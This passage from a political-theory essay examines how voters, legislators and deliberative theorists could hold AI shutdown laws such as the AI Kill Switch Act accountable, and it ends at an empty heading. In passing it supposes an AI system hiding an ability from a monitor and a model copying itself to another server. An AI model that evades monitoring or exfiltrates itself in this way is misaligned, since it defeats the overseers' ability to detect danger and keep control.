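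Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, distinguishes gyroscopic representatives from Burke's trustees, whom they seem to resemble. To her, "trustee" suggests a superior class who know what is good for everyone else, whereas voters often choose gyroscopic representatives who seem much like themselves. The trustee standard does not need Burke's hierarchy. A nurse in Congress can judge for herself how a shutdown would affect hospitals without claiming to be wiser than the people who elected her.

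An inattentive public might still be well served if its representatives fear what it will think later (anticipatory representation) or want to do the right thing anyway (gyroscopic representation).

### Influence without attention

V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) describes "latent opinion," which would become active if something provoked it. Politicians have to guess at it before they act. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) builds a theory of Congress around this kind of guesswork. Attentive publics know about an issue and have preferences about it, while inattentive publics do not. A legislator who wants to be reelected has to consider both. According to reading notes on Arnold's book, she must guess what inattentive publics would want if they knew about the issue, and how likely it is that an "instigator" will tell them.

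With a shutdown law that nobody follows, the process might go like this:

1. A legislator reads the draft and imagines the Secretary using the power, perhaps to shut down for a week a system that payroll companies rely on.
2. She guesses how her constituents would react to getting paid late.
3. She estimates the chance that a challenger, a newspaper or a trade association would connect the shutdown with her vote.
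4. She asks for changes to the bill now, such as a time limit or advance arrangements for essential services.

If all this happens, her constituents have influenced a law without knowing it exists. This is the theory's most attractive feature for defenders of quiet contingency planning, but it depends on the legislator thinking the danger to her seat is worth worrying about.

For a rare event, the fear of losing votes may not be enough to make a legislator insist on a careful plan. Suppose voting for a careless draft would lose her ten percentage points at the next election if the plan failed publicly. If the chance of the trigger occurring before then is 5%, and the chance of anyone connecting the failure with her vote is 50%, her expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. A company or campaign group that dislikes the stricter version could easily do her more harm. The threat of a larger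 disaster doesn't strengthen her incentive much, because the most voters can take from her is her seat, whether the failure disrupts a day's work or kills thousands of people.

Some direct evidence also bears on whether anyone tells voters what their representatives have done. Clinton and Tessin (2008), in *Oversight, Accountability, and Constituency Ignorance*, list the conditions that Arnold thought inattentive citizens need in order to control legislators. Incumbents must value reelection. Citizens must care about outcomes and be able to form views about policies and evaluate an incumbent's record. Some activists must also have a reason to watch legislators and tell citizens when they go wrong.

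Clinton and Tessin tested whether such activists alert voters. During the 2000 congressional campaigns, they surveyed nearly 13,000 people in 432 House districts about two major votes, the impeachment of President Bill Clinton in 1998 and the normalization of trade relations with China in 2000. They asked people how they would have voted and whether they knew how their representative had. If challengers and interest groups were alerting voters, people should have known more in districts where the representative had gone against local opinion, but disagreement made only a small difference. The few who knew were mostly well-educated people who already followed politics. Strong challengers were no more likely to run in districts where the incumbent had voted against local opinion, and almost no television advertising mentioned either vote.

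Many representatives in these cases had voted against local opinion, which counts against a defense the theory's supporters might offer, that silence means legislators are behaving well enough to avoid setting off an alarm. Two votes are a small sample, though, and Clinton and Tessin cite other research in which incumbents with more extreme voting records lost votes. Voters may punish a pattern of behavior without being able to name a single vote. That gives members a reason to stay close to their districts in general, but little reason to take special care over one obscure bill.

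Unlike these votes, a shutdown law would make news if the Secretary used it, and reporters would want to know who had passed it. This difference helps the theory. So latent opinion probably gives legislators more reason to worry about a shutdown that goes wrong than about a failure to order one. It may also tempt them to leave the hard choices to the Secretary, who would then take most of the blame.

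### Who can sound the alarm

Once a law gives power to an official, the legislature as well as voters must check how the official uses it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways legislators do this. In "police patrol" oversight, they inspect an agency's work themselves to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let affected citizens and groups challenge the agency and complain to Congress, then wait for complaints. Fire alarm oversight saves legislators a great deal of time, so a Congress that seems inactive may still have control.

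Under the published draft of the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order has an effective fire alarm, since it can challenge the order formally and call every member of Congress it knows. Users can only complain. If the Secretary fails to act when an AI system is dangerous, there may be no alarm. For example, the system might have hidden an ability from a monitor. The only people outside government in a position to know would be the company's own staff, and their employer would be reluctant to see its product shut down. The draft also protects information that companies submit, which would make the danger even harder for campaigners or journalists to notice. Congress would therefore hear much more about the power being overused than about it being neglected.

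A legislator also has to decide that a complaint is worth her time. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that rules and procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not remove it. Legislators' interest does seem to matter. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is badly designed to provide it. Hearings after a first shutdown could thus improve the second, but they would come too late for anyone the first one harmed.

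### What voters reward

Natural disasters are a good test of whether elections encourage planning for rare events, because governments can spend money before and after a disaster but don't control when one strikes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in U.S. counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted flood control, hazard mitigation and emergency planning as preparedness, and payments for crop losses, debris removal and similar needs as relief.

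They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with damage, relief spending and preparedness spending over the three years before each election. They controlled for the party's previous vote share, lasting differences between counties and national swings. In effect, this compares each county with itself at other elections, so a county that always votes Republican and always floods does not distort the result.

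Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so this saved $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Counting later cycles as well, with a 4% annual interest rate and a 6% annual loss of effectiveness, each dollar saved about $15. These figures are averages, and governments presumably do the most urgent projects first, so another dollar would have saved somewhat less. Despite these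 returns, the federal government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Healy and Malhotra also tried to find out why voters behaved like this:

- Voters might not know which president to thank for a project that took many years. But projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either.
- They might remember only recent spending. But looking only at the year before the election gave similar results.
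- They might notice only big projects. But there was no sign that larger ones did better.
- They might prefer money that comes to them personally. This explanation did better, since direct payments to individuals won votes and relief that benefited whole communities did not.

The last explanation is hard to test for preparedness, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

Despite these results, voters do sometimes support preparedness. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including majorities in counties that would get little of the benefit. But such interest fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern.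 The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

Governments may be able to make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave grants to 57 communities under a program called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. Living with danger does not seem to be enough by itself to increase support for preparedness. More recent survey research found that Americans in fire-prone areas or on hurricane coasts were no more willing than others to back spending on it.

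These findings probably apply to the work that makes AI shutdown powers safe to use, even though the powers themselves poll well. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the September 11 attacks as a case in which governments invested heavily in prevention because everyone could see it. A shutdown law is probably similar on the day it passes, when its sponsors can announce that they have done something about dangerous AI. The work needed to use it safely is less visible, like maintaining a levee. Somebody has to rehearse a shutdown, hire engineers who can check a company's claims, and make sure that hospitals have a fallback. Legislators can expect very little credit for funding this work, although they can expect credit for creating the power.

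### Answering for a plan that outlasts its authors

Voters may never judge a legislator on a contingency plan. If nobody uses a shutdown law for 20 years, the dangerous event may never have happened, companies may have been more careful because the law existed, or a Secretary may have missed a trigger. Voters will have trouble telling which. Even if they could, the result would be a poor guide to the quality of the decision, just as a family that buys fire insurance has not made a mistake if the house never burns down. The quality of the decision depends on whether it was sensible given what the legislators knew, and voters can judge that only if the legislators left a record of their reasons.

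If the plan is used after the legislators who passed it have left office, voters can blame their party, but this does little good if both parties supported the law. Voters can also blame current members for leaving it in force. That is fair if those members have considered the law and decided to keep it, but many may not know that it exists. The long terms that *Federalist 63* recommends would help only a little, because a law can easily stay in force longer than a senator stays in office.

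The best reply for a defender of the trustee standard is that it never relied mainly on punishment. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, contrasts two ways of getting someone to act on your behalf. You can hire a person whose goals differ from yours, then watch them closely and threaten sanctions. Or you can take more care to choose someone who already shares your goals and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and then watch them much less. She argues that careful selection is efficient when the agent faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly. A legislator drafting an emergency law meets all three conditions.

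Mansbridge also argues in her 2005 article that tighter electoral control can do harm, because elections tempt politicians to favor the short term and close supervision can weaken the motivation of people who already want to do good work. She cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles over three sessions. Those paid in the second session did fewer puzzles in the third, when the pay had stopped, than those who were never paid. Solving puzzles is very different from serving in Congress, but the general worry seems reasonable.

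She emphasizes having representatives account for their decisions rather than sanctioning them. In "narrative" accountability, representatives explain what they did and why, as the U.S. Supreme Court does in its opinions. In "deliberative" accountability, representatives and constituents question each other. Legislators may still negotiate in private if they publish their reasons and the facts behind them. Giving an account solves much of the problem with plans that outlast their authors, because a legislator can explain her vote the week she casts it, even if the power is used only after she leaves office or is never used.

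This reply is a strong answer to the objection that voters cannot punish a legislator who has retired, but it does not address the person who will give the order. A voter may have chosen her representative with great care, but the power will belong to a Secretary whom some future president appoints, and the voter's trust in her representative does not extend to that Secretary. A conscientious legislator can partly address this by imagining the Secretary she would least like to see in charge and asking whether the bill would still be safe. Members of both parties would probably write narrower laws if they did this.

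Selection also requires voters to know something about candidates' judgment. Few candidates have a record that shows how they would handle an unprecedented emergency, so voters would have to rely on party labels and candidates' conduct in other matters. Giving an account also does not fully substitute for public attention. A legislator can publish her reasons even if hardly anyone reads them, and opponents and reporters can check them later. But deliberative accountability requires constituents to ask questions, which they cannot do about a law they have never heard of.

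## Informed public attention: what it means and how much exists

Informed public attention means that citizens know about a plan and understand it well enough to judge it. This definition leaves open how much they must understand and how many of them must understand it. Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether "the public was informed" of an emergency law because they answer those questions differently.

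### Thirteen meanings of one claim

Attention to a plan comes in four levels. For the AI Kill Switch Act, they look like this:

- Publication: anyone who looks for the draft can read it on the website of Lieu's office.
- Awareness: people have heard that the bill exists.
- Understanding: people know roughly what would trigger the power and what it could cost them. They know, for example, that the Secretary could act before anyone came to harm, and that an order would have no end date.
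- Weighing: people have compared the bill with alternatives, such as requiring a judge's approval or granting no power at all.

At least four audiences could also be required to reach a level: everyone the plan binds, a majority of them, an attentive minority (reporters, trade associations, campaigners and specialists), or a random sample of people who study the plan. Publication depends only on the document, so it doesn't need an audience. Each of the other three levels can apply to any of the four audiences, which, with publication, makes thirteen possible meanings. Five of them come up most often.

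| "The public was informed" | What would show it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The text is on an official website | Anyone who has read it |
| A majority aware | Most people in a survey have heard of the bill | Any idea of what it does |
| An attentive minority understands | Hospital associations and AI researchers can describe the trigger and criticize it | People whom no association speaks for |
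| A majority understands | Most people can say who gives the order and when it ends | Any thought about other options |
| A sample has weighed it | A few hundred randomly chosen people have studied the bill and its rivals | Everyone else's awareness |

A plan can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. After a bitter row in the press, nearly everyone might have heard of a law but hardly anyone could describe it. A dull bill might get excellent scrutiny from 300 specialists and no attention from anyone else. When a minister and a critic disagree about whether the public was informed, the minister usually means that the law was published and a minority paid attention, while the critic usually means that most people had never heard of it.

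The minimalist standard requires only that a plan be published. The trustee standard requires more, because legislators have little reason to fear latent public opinion unless someone understands the law well enough to warn everyone else. The deliberative standard requires that people were able to examine and contest the reasons for a plan, so it seems they must at least have been able to find out about it easily.

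It would be unreasonable to require a majority to understand every law. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins studied how much voters knew about Proposition 7, a California ballot measure of November 2008 that would have required utilities to generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The two campaigns spent a combined total of almost $40 million. Student volunteers asked 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego what share of renewable energy the measure required, whether it limited increases in electricity bills, and which side the gas and electric companies had taken.

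Only 2.4% of the voters in the analysis answered all three correctly, even though they were much better educated than the city as a whole and the 50% requirement was on the ballot they had just filled in. Some may have read the figure, made up their minds and forgotten it, so the test probably understates how many understood the measure when they voted. But these voters had decided the policy directly, after a loud campaign about it. If so few of them could recall its main terms, a majority will hardly ever understand a law that Congress passes on their behalf. Almost all legislation, including tax codes and food safety rules, would fail a rule that required majority understanding, so such a rule can't explain what is especially troubling about a quiet shutdown law.

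### Why it may not pay to know

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that ignorance about politics can be rational. Learning about policy takes time, and because one vote almost never decides an election, that effort is very unlikely to change which government a citizen gets. Downs concluded that an election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed" (quoted in DBx 2017, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

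The argument is easy to put into numbers. The value to a voter of studying a policy before an election is roughly

p × q × V × t

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the election, and q is the chance that studying leads her to switch to the better candidate. V is how much better that candidate's policy is, in dollars, if it takes effect, and t is the chance that it takes effect. For an ordinary tax change, t is close to 1, but for a contingency plan it is the chance that the trigger occurs.

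*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated p for the 2008 presidential election from state polls. It was about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter, and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a single vote mattered most. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose q is 1%, the better policy is worth $1,000 to each person, a contingency plan has a 5% chance of ever being needed, and the hour a voter spends reading is worth $20 to her.

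| Whose benefit she counts | Tax change (t = 1) | Contingency plan (t = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $0.00000017 | $0.000000008 |
| That of 300 million people | $50 | $2.50 |

If she counts only her own benefit, she should read about neither policy. The second row reflects the philosopher Toby Ord's point in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). In an election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The total benefit grows with the number of people affected, so for a voter who cares about all of them, the larger benefit roughly offsets the smaller chance of being decisive. She therefore has a good reason to spend an hour reading about the tax change, but with these numbers she should still skip the contingency plan, because it will probably never matter.

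This result depends on the stakes. If the better plan were worth $20,000 to each person when the emergency came, she ought to read about it despite the low probability. A plan for a real catastrophe could easily be worth that much. But V measures the difference between the candidates, so it is zero when both support the same shutdown law. Studying the law then can't improve her vote, though it might help her write a good letter to Congress.

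There are good reasons to doubt that people reason this way. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, points out that Downs's argument proves too much, since it also implies that people shouldn't bother to vote. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance yes rational no* (2013) cites a survey in which 89% of voters said influencing government policy was a very or somewhat important reason for voting. People who had calculated that their votes were worthless would not give that reason.

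If voters overestimate the power of their votes, their ignorance must have some other cause. The simplest explanation is that they don't know there is anything to learn. This fits contingency plans especially well, since hardly anyone considers reading a shutdown law and decides against it. The cause also affects whether a government should send out leaflets about the law. Someone who has decided that politics isn't worth her time will ignore a leaflet, but someone who has never heard of the law might read one with interest.

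### Whether cues can replace knowledge

Voters may not need to know the details if they know who is on which side. The best-known evidence comes from California in 1988. Car insurance premiums were high and rising, the legislature was deadlocked, and five rival reform measures went on a ballot with 29 propositions in total. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored one of the five, trial lawyers sponsored another, and the insurance industry sponsored two.

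In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters about these measures, testing how much they knew about the contents and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones, differing by less than three percentage points on every measure. Badly informed voters who didn't know it differed from well-informed ones by about 8 to 49 points, with the widest gap on Nader's measure. Lupia gave some credit for answers that people left blank. Stricter scoring makes the first two groups look less alike, but the pattern holds.

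Cues work only under certain conditions. In the model Lupia (2004) describes in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, a listener choosing between two options follows a speaker's advice only if she thinks the speaker knows something useful and probably wants what she wants. Outside pressures, such as a penalty for lying or a chance that someone will check, can make up for a lack of shared interests. In laboratory versions, people heard from an adviser who might profit from their mistakes, then earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Lupia (1991) had already found, in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that rational voters can choose the outcome they like least when no credible cue is available.

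An AI shutdown law is a difficult case under these conditions. A driver in 1988 could guess that what insurers wanted would probably cost her money. An AI company that opposes a shutdown bill may be protecting its revenue, or it may have noticed that the bill would cut off hospitals without warning. The people who understand the technology best often work for the companies, which makes their interests the hardest to judge. Party labels don't help when the sponsors come from both parties. The 1988 campaigns also spent more than $80 million, which helped make the cues hard to miss, and nobody spends that much on an uncontroversial bill.

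Even a good cue helps a voter only with a yes-or-no choice. Lupia counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. Knowing who supports a shutdown bill might lead her to that choice, but she won't learn from it whether the bill should have a time limit.

The San Diego exit poll casts some doubt on whether knowledge of any kind helps people vote in line with their preferences. Burnett and colleagues first asked people whether they favored a substantial increase in renewable energy even if it raised electricity rates, and later asked how they had voted on Proposition 7. About 26% had voted against their stated preference. Voters who knew the facts did no better than those who knew the utilities' position, which agrees with Lupia, but neither group did measurably better than voters who knew nothing.

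Nearly 36% of voters who favored renewable energy voted no, while only 12.5% of those who didn't favor it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suggest that many people vote no as a defense when a measure is complicated. They also concede that some supporters of renewable energy may have rejected this particular measure because they understood it, in which case their votes weren't mistakes. This makes the poll fairly weak evidence that cues fail. But voters who can't make sense of a ballot measure can at least vote against it, a protection they lack when a legislature passes a law they haven't heard of.

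In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels tested the optimistic view on a much larger scale, using national surveys taken after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how the vote changed with political information among voters with similar social and demographic characteristics, then used that relationship to predict how each person would have voted if fully informed. For example, if 60% of the least informed and 45% of the best informed middle-aged Catholic women without a college degree voted for the incumbent, Bartels would infer that the least informed women in this group were 15 percentage points more likely to support the incumbent than they would have been with full information.

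Actual votes differed from these predictions by about ten percentage points on average. *How smart is the American voter?* places people's choices about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. The errors didn't cancel out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

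One weakness of this method is that well-informed people may differ from badly informed people in ways that a survey doesn't record, such as how much they enjoy arguing about politics, and those differences may explain some of the gap in their votes. Still, presidential elections should be the easiest case for cues, because the ballot shows each candidate's party. Lupia and Bartels can both be right, because a voter with a reliable cue can do well without details, but a large share of the electorate doesn't have one or doesn't use it.

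Bartels's figure for incumbents should also worry minimalists, because they rely on voters being able to remove their rulers. If voters' ignorance adds nearly five percentage points to a sitting president's vote share, it makes removal harder and could easily decide a close election.

### Waiting for an alarm

Zaller accepts that most people will never follow politics closely and asks what kind of news would serve them. He rejects what he calls the Full News standard, under which the news should give citizens enough information to form opinions on all the major issues. His alternative borrows from the historian Michael Schudson, who compares a good citizen to a parent watching small children at a swimming pool. The parent is ready to act if something goes wrong but isn't gathering information. Zaller wants journalists to alert such citizens with an occasional "burglar alarm," meaning intense,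 dramatic and entertaining coverage of an important problem in so many outlets that few people could miss it.

One of his reasons concerns how well an attentive minority can represent the public. Zaller compares reactions to the scandals of Presidents Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton, and finds that the best-informed Democrats and Republicans were the furthest apart. Information had made them more partisan, or at least no fairer. Poorly informed voters are the most likely to change sides between elections, so they have the most influence on who wins. Zaller fears that heavier news coverage would drive these voters away. If he is right, the few people who follow a shutdown bill closely may understand it well and still be poor judges of what everyone else would think.

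Burglar-alarm coverage suits contingency plans only if it comes while the legislature is considering them. The obvious moment for dramatic coverage is when an official uses the power, but by then it is too late for anyone to object to the law. Zaller's own reasoning supports the earlier timing, because he doesn't want frenzied coverage during emergencies, which could lead the public to overreact. Nothing exciting is happening at that earlier stage, but he allows reporters to use "simulated drama" when the real thing is absent. A government could help by rehearsing a shutdown in public. Viewers would learn more about the law from a television report at a hospital that has switched off its AI systems for an hour than from a summary of the law's clauses.

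Bennett (2003) replies in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* that the news already works like this, with bad results. Alarms ring constantly, often about things that don't matter, and people stop watching because the news is so sensational. Some false alarms also do damage. In the early 1990s, American television increased its coverage of murder and other violent crime while murder rates were falling and other serious crime was roughly flat. Politicians responded with laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, often for relatively minor offenses.

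Bennett also objects that Zaller has no remedy for problems that set off no alarm. Reporters tend to cover an issue when officials fight about it in public. If the officials agree, or all benefit from silence, there is no story, however important the issue. His example is the many congressional districts without a real contest, which incumbents have no reason to complain about. He thinks the Full News standard is valuable even though no newspaper meets it, because journalists who believe in it will check whether an alarm is false and look for problems that nobody has raised.

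The second objection is more serious for contingency plans. When a shutdown bill has sponsors from both parties, reporters have no conflict to cover, so a lack of coverage may only mean that the politicians agree. Zaller's best answer is that interest groups can also raise the alarm. They might do so over a clause that threatens an industry, but they are less likely to do so over a badly drafted time limit, because the people it would harm don't yet know it will affect them.

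### Whether people want a say

Public attention would matter less if people were happy to leave these decisions to others. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans are. They argued that people dislike political conflict, don't want to spend more time on policy, and would gladly leave decisions to leaders who understand ordinary lives and aren't in politics for themselves. Someone who feels this way might be annoyed to receive a leaflet about a shutdown law.

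By contrast, Michael Neblo and colleagues found in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010) that many more people were willing to take part in political discussions than skeptics had expected. They asked a large national sample about their willingness, and also gave people a real invitation to discuss policy with their own member of Congress and recorded who turned up. Willingness was greatest among people who were less likely to take part in ordinary party politics, apparently because they saw the discussions as an alternative to it.

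People who are disgusted with politicians might want to be left alone or might want a better way to take part, and which one a survey finds depends partly on what it offers them. Talking to a member of Congress is also more appealing than reading a bill. But the response to real invitations makes it hard to treat inattention as consent. Many people who would never have looked for a discussion accepted one when asked, so the fact that few voters follow a shutdown bill doesn't show that they would turn down a chance to discuss it.

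Survey experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic measured attitudes to emergency procedure more directly. In *When do citizens tolerate democratic violations?*, Papp and Nkansah showed 1,000 Hungarians descriptions of emergency governments and asked how democratic each one was. The governments differed in their treatment of elections, parliament and civil liberties, and in their death rates and economic growth. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

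People rated a government as more democratic if parliament took part in making laws, or at least approved the government's decrees afterwards, though they cared less about parliament when the death rate was rising. They were very willing to let public health experts take over from elected politicians. They wanted a fixed end to emergency powers only when health and the economy were both doing well. But they defended freedom of speech and assembly whatever the conditions.

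American evidence is even less encouraging for legislatures. In a 2021 study, Kenneth Lowande and Jon Rogowski found no clear difference in support between pandemic policies the president adopted alone and those Congress passed.

These results concern only perceived legitimacy. Hungary had also seen years of democratic decline before the pandemic, so its citizens may have had unusually low expectations of parliament. The finding about end dates is still useful, because if people stop insisting on a time limit once an emergency is severe, public pressure won't produce one when it is most needed. It is better to write the limit into law beforehand, when people would still ask for it, although hardly anyone is paying attention then.

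### AI shutdown plans and the 2026 elections

In the November 3, 2026 election, voters had little opportunity to judge any specific shutdown plan. The AI Kill Switch Act was three months old and still in committee. Voters could reward or punish its sponsors for proposing it, but the House had held no floor vote they could use to judge anyone else. If Congress passes the bill in the lame-duck session, the first regular House election after the vote will be in November 2028.

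Californians had even less information when they voted, because Newsom released his recommendations for a shutdown authority fifteen days after the election of the legislature that will consider them. In Britain, the last general election was in July 2024, long before Sobel proposed the clause on data centers.

This timing matters more than how often candidates talked about AI. A candidate can spend a whole campaign on AI and jobs, or on the electricity that data centers use, without mentioning who should be able to shut a system down. A voter who heard all of it might still not know that a shutdown bill existed. So even a survey in which most voters named AI as a major concern would not show how many knew about any of the three proposals.

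A better survey would copy the San Diego exit poll and ask a few factual questions before asking for an opinion. For the American draft, it could ask who would give the order (the Secretary of Homeland Security), whether someone must be harmed first (no), and when the order would end (no fixed date). A respondent who knew these answers would understand the parts of the bill most likely to affect her. The survey could then ask which of those answers she would change, to see whether she had weighed the alternatives.

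## Deliberative endorsement: when deference becomes blind

Probably few voters could answer those questions about the American draft. Deliberative democrats are the theorists most likely to treat this as a fault in the law itself, because they believe lawmakers owe reasons to the people they bind. They disagree about whether those people must take in the reasons or lawmakers need only offer them openly and answer objections.

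### What lawmakers owe the people they bind

The deliberative standard owes most to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. His *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) starts from Rousseau's idea that democratic citizens obey only laws they have given themselves. Millions of people cannot draft a statute together, so public discussion has to connect them to the laws by testing the opinions that eventually shape decisions. Habermas objects to Schumpeter's model because its voters only choose between candidates and slogans, and leave judgment on the issues to the winners.

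Yet Habermas asks fairly little of the mass public in normal times. Citizens should form well-informed, competing opinions on relevant issues and vote accordingly, and the parliament they elect then deliberates and decides. A shutdown bill with sponsors in both parties may fail even this test, because the public may have no competing opinions about it for an election to reflect. But Habermas is describing the political system as a whole, and he doesn't say that every statute must be publicly debated.

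The American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a more hypothetical test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). He argued that decisions are legitimate if they could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. The agreement doesn't have to actually occur, although Cohen also expects institutions to give citizens a real framework for public argument. A shutdown law that hardly anyone read might therefore be legitimate if people were free to challenge it and the reasons for it were good enough to convince them.

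Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American political theorists, say more about what officials have to do. Their book *Democracy and Disagreement* relies on three principles, which the interviewer lists in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001): reciprocity, publicity and accountability. For a shutdown law, they come to roughly this:

- Reciprocity: lawmakers give reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. The bill's sponsors would have to explain why users should accept losing a service they depend on.
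- Publicity: lawmakers give these reasons in the open, in terms the users can understand. A risk score that nobody explains would not be enough.
- Accountability: officials answer to the people they bind, and respond when those people object.

Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, add that a reason must not be merely procedural, such as "because the majority favors the war." This rules out the secretary's first answer to the angry user, that majorities in both chambers had passed the law. The user already knows that, and wants to know why the legislators thought the power was worth the risk to her.

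Gutmann and Thompson's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration spent months making its case to Congress and the United Nations, then cut the argument short by invading. Gutmann and Thompson think the debate was poor but still did some good. Because the administration had committed itself to specific reasons, above all the threat from weapons of mass destruction, critics could later check those reasons and find them inadequate. Critics have much less to check when a secretary orders a shutdown without explaining why.

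Gutmann and Thompson also allow decisions that nobody debates at the time, including executive orders, as long as officials justify this way of deciding at some point in a deliberative process. Congress could therefore debate whether one official should be able to halt an AI system, and the official could later halt it without a new debate.

Cohen, Gutmann and Thompson require an open process of reason-giving but allow the public to ignore it. Habermas requires an actual public that informs itself and argues, though only about the most important issues. None of them requires most people to understand every law. That standard would be hard to meet, since few voters can recall the main terms of a measure they have just voted on.

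### Lafont's argument

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has the most demanding view of the public's part. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, attacks proposals that would get better or faster decisions by going around the citizens. The term "blind deference" is central to the book, and means obeying decisions over which one has no effective control and whose reasons one cannot check. The argument runs as follows:

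1. Democracy is self-government, so people who must obey the laws should be able to identify with them and endorse them as their own.
2. People can do this only if they have some effective control over what the laws say, or some way to tell whether the reasons for them are reasons they could accept.
3. People who defer blindly have neither.
4. Rule by experts, bare majority procedure and rule by randomly selected citizens all expect people to defer blindly.
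5. Therefore none of the three is self-government, however good its decisions are.

Rule by lot shows why Lafont does not think equality is enough. Suppose a different random group of citizens settled each political question. Everyone would have the same chance of being selected, so nobody would dominate anyone else. But a person outside the group would have to obey its decision without knowing whether it rested on reasons she could accept.

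Being right is not enough either. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, recalls the book's example of a mother who wants her son to stop texting while driving. Even if she is certain that his arguments are bad, she owes him an answer, because only then can he come to accept the rule instead of merely submitting to it. Answering him also exposes her own view to challenge, and if they were arguing about his vegan diet, she might turn out to be wrong.

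Habermas finds the example unconvincing and doubts that anyone can separate the two tasks neatly. An engineer can establish that a model has copied itself to another server before persuading anyone else. But Habermas thinks a rule about what people must put up with is justified only if it serves everyone's interests equally, and that the people who have to live with the rule must help work out whether it does. If he is right, officials cannot settle in private what a fair shutdown law would be and then explain it to the public.

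### Three kinds of blindness

Lafont distinguished three senses of "blind" after several critics took the word in different ways. Each sense might apply to a user who receives a shutdown notice.

| Kind of blindness | What the user lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect the official to decide as she would if she had thought about it with the relevant information | She has no idea whether the Secretary would accept a small risk of disaster to keep hospital systems running |
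| Reflective | Any reason at all to defer to this official | She complies because the notice looks official |
| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | She doesn't know what model weights are |

Lafont objects only to political blindness. Reflective blindness leaves a person without control, but avoiding it isn't enough to give her control. For example, the user might trust the Secretary because he is a brilliant engineer and still not know whether he shares her priorities. Informational blindness is harmless if she has some reason to think the decision-maker shares them. So Lafont can accept a public that knows almost nothing about how AI works, though she is sometimes read as demanding expert citizens.

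Suppose the user voted for her representative because they had similar views about safety and how far to trust the government. She then has some reason to expect the representative voted on the quiet shutdown law as she would have, and Lafont counts this as ordinary representation. So Congress may have passed the law without asking her to defer blindly, even though she had never heard of it.

The Secretary's decision is harder to defend. If the law specifies exactly when the Secretary may act, what the order may do and when it ends, the representative has already made most of the important choices, and the user's reasons for trusting the representative apply to them. If the law lets the Secretary act in any "loss-of-control scenario" for as long as he likes, the result depends on the priorities of someone the user and her representative may never have heard of. The user's deference becomes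 blind roughly at the point where the law leaves the important choices to the Secretary.

People who voted for the president who appointed the Secretary may have some idea of what he will do. So may people who voted against that president, and they may expect to hate it. Lafont's definition of blind deference still covers these opponents, because they have no reason to expect a decision they would endorse, though "blind" is an odd word for people who may see what is coming but lack control over it. A plan that avoids blind deference could still be undemocratic in other ways, since Lafont (2020), in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts*, treats avoiding it as only a minimal condition of self-government.

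### Goodin's middle ground

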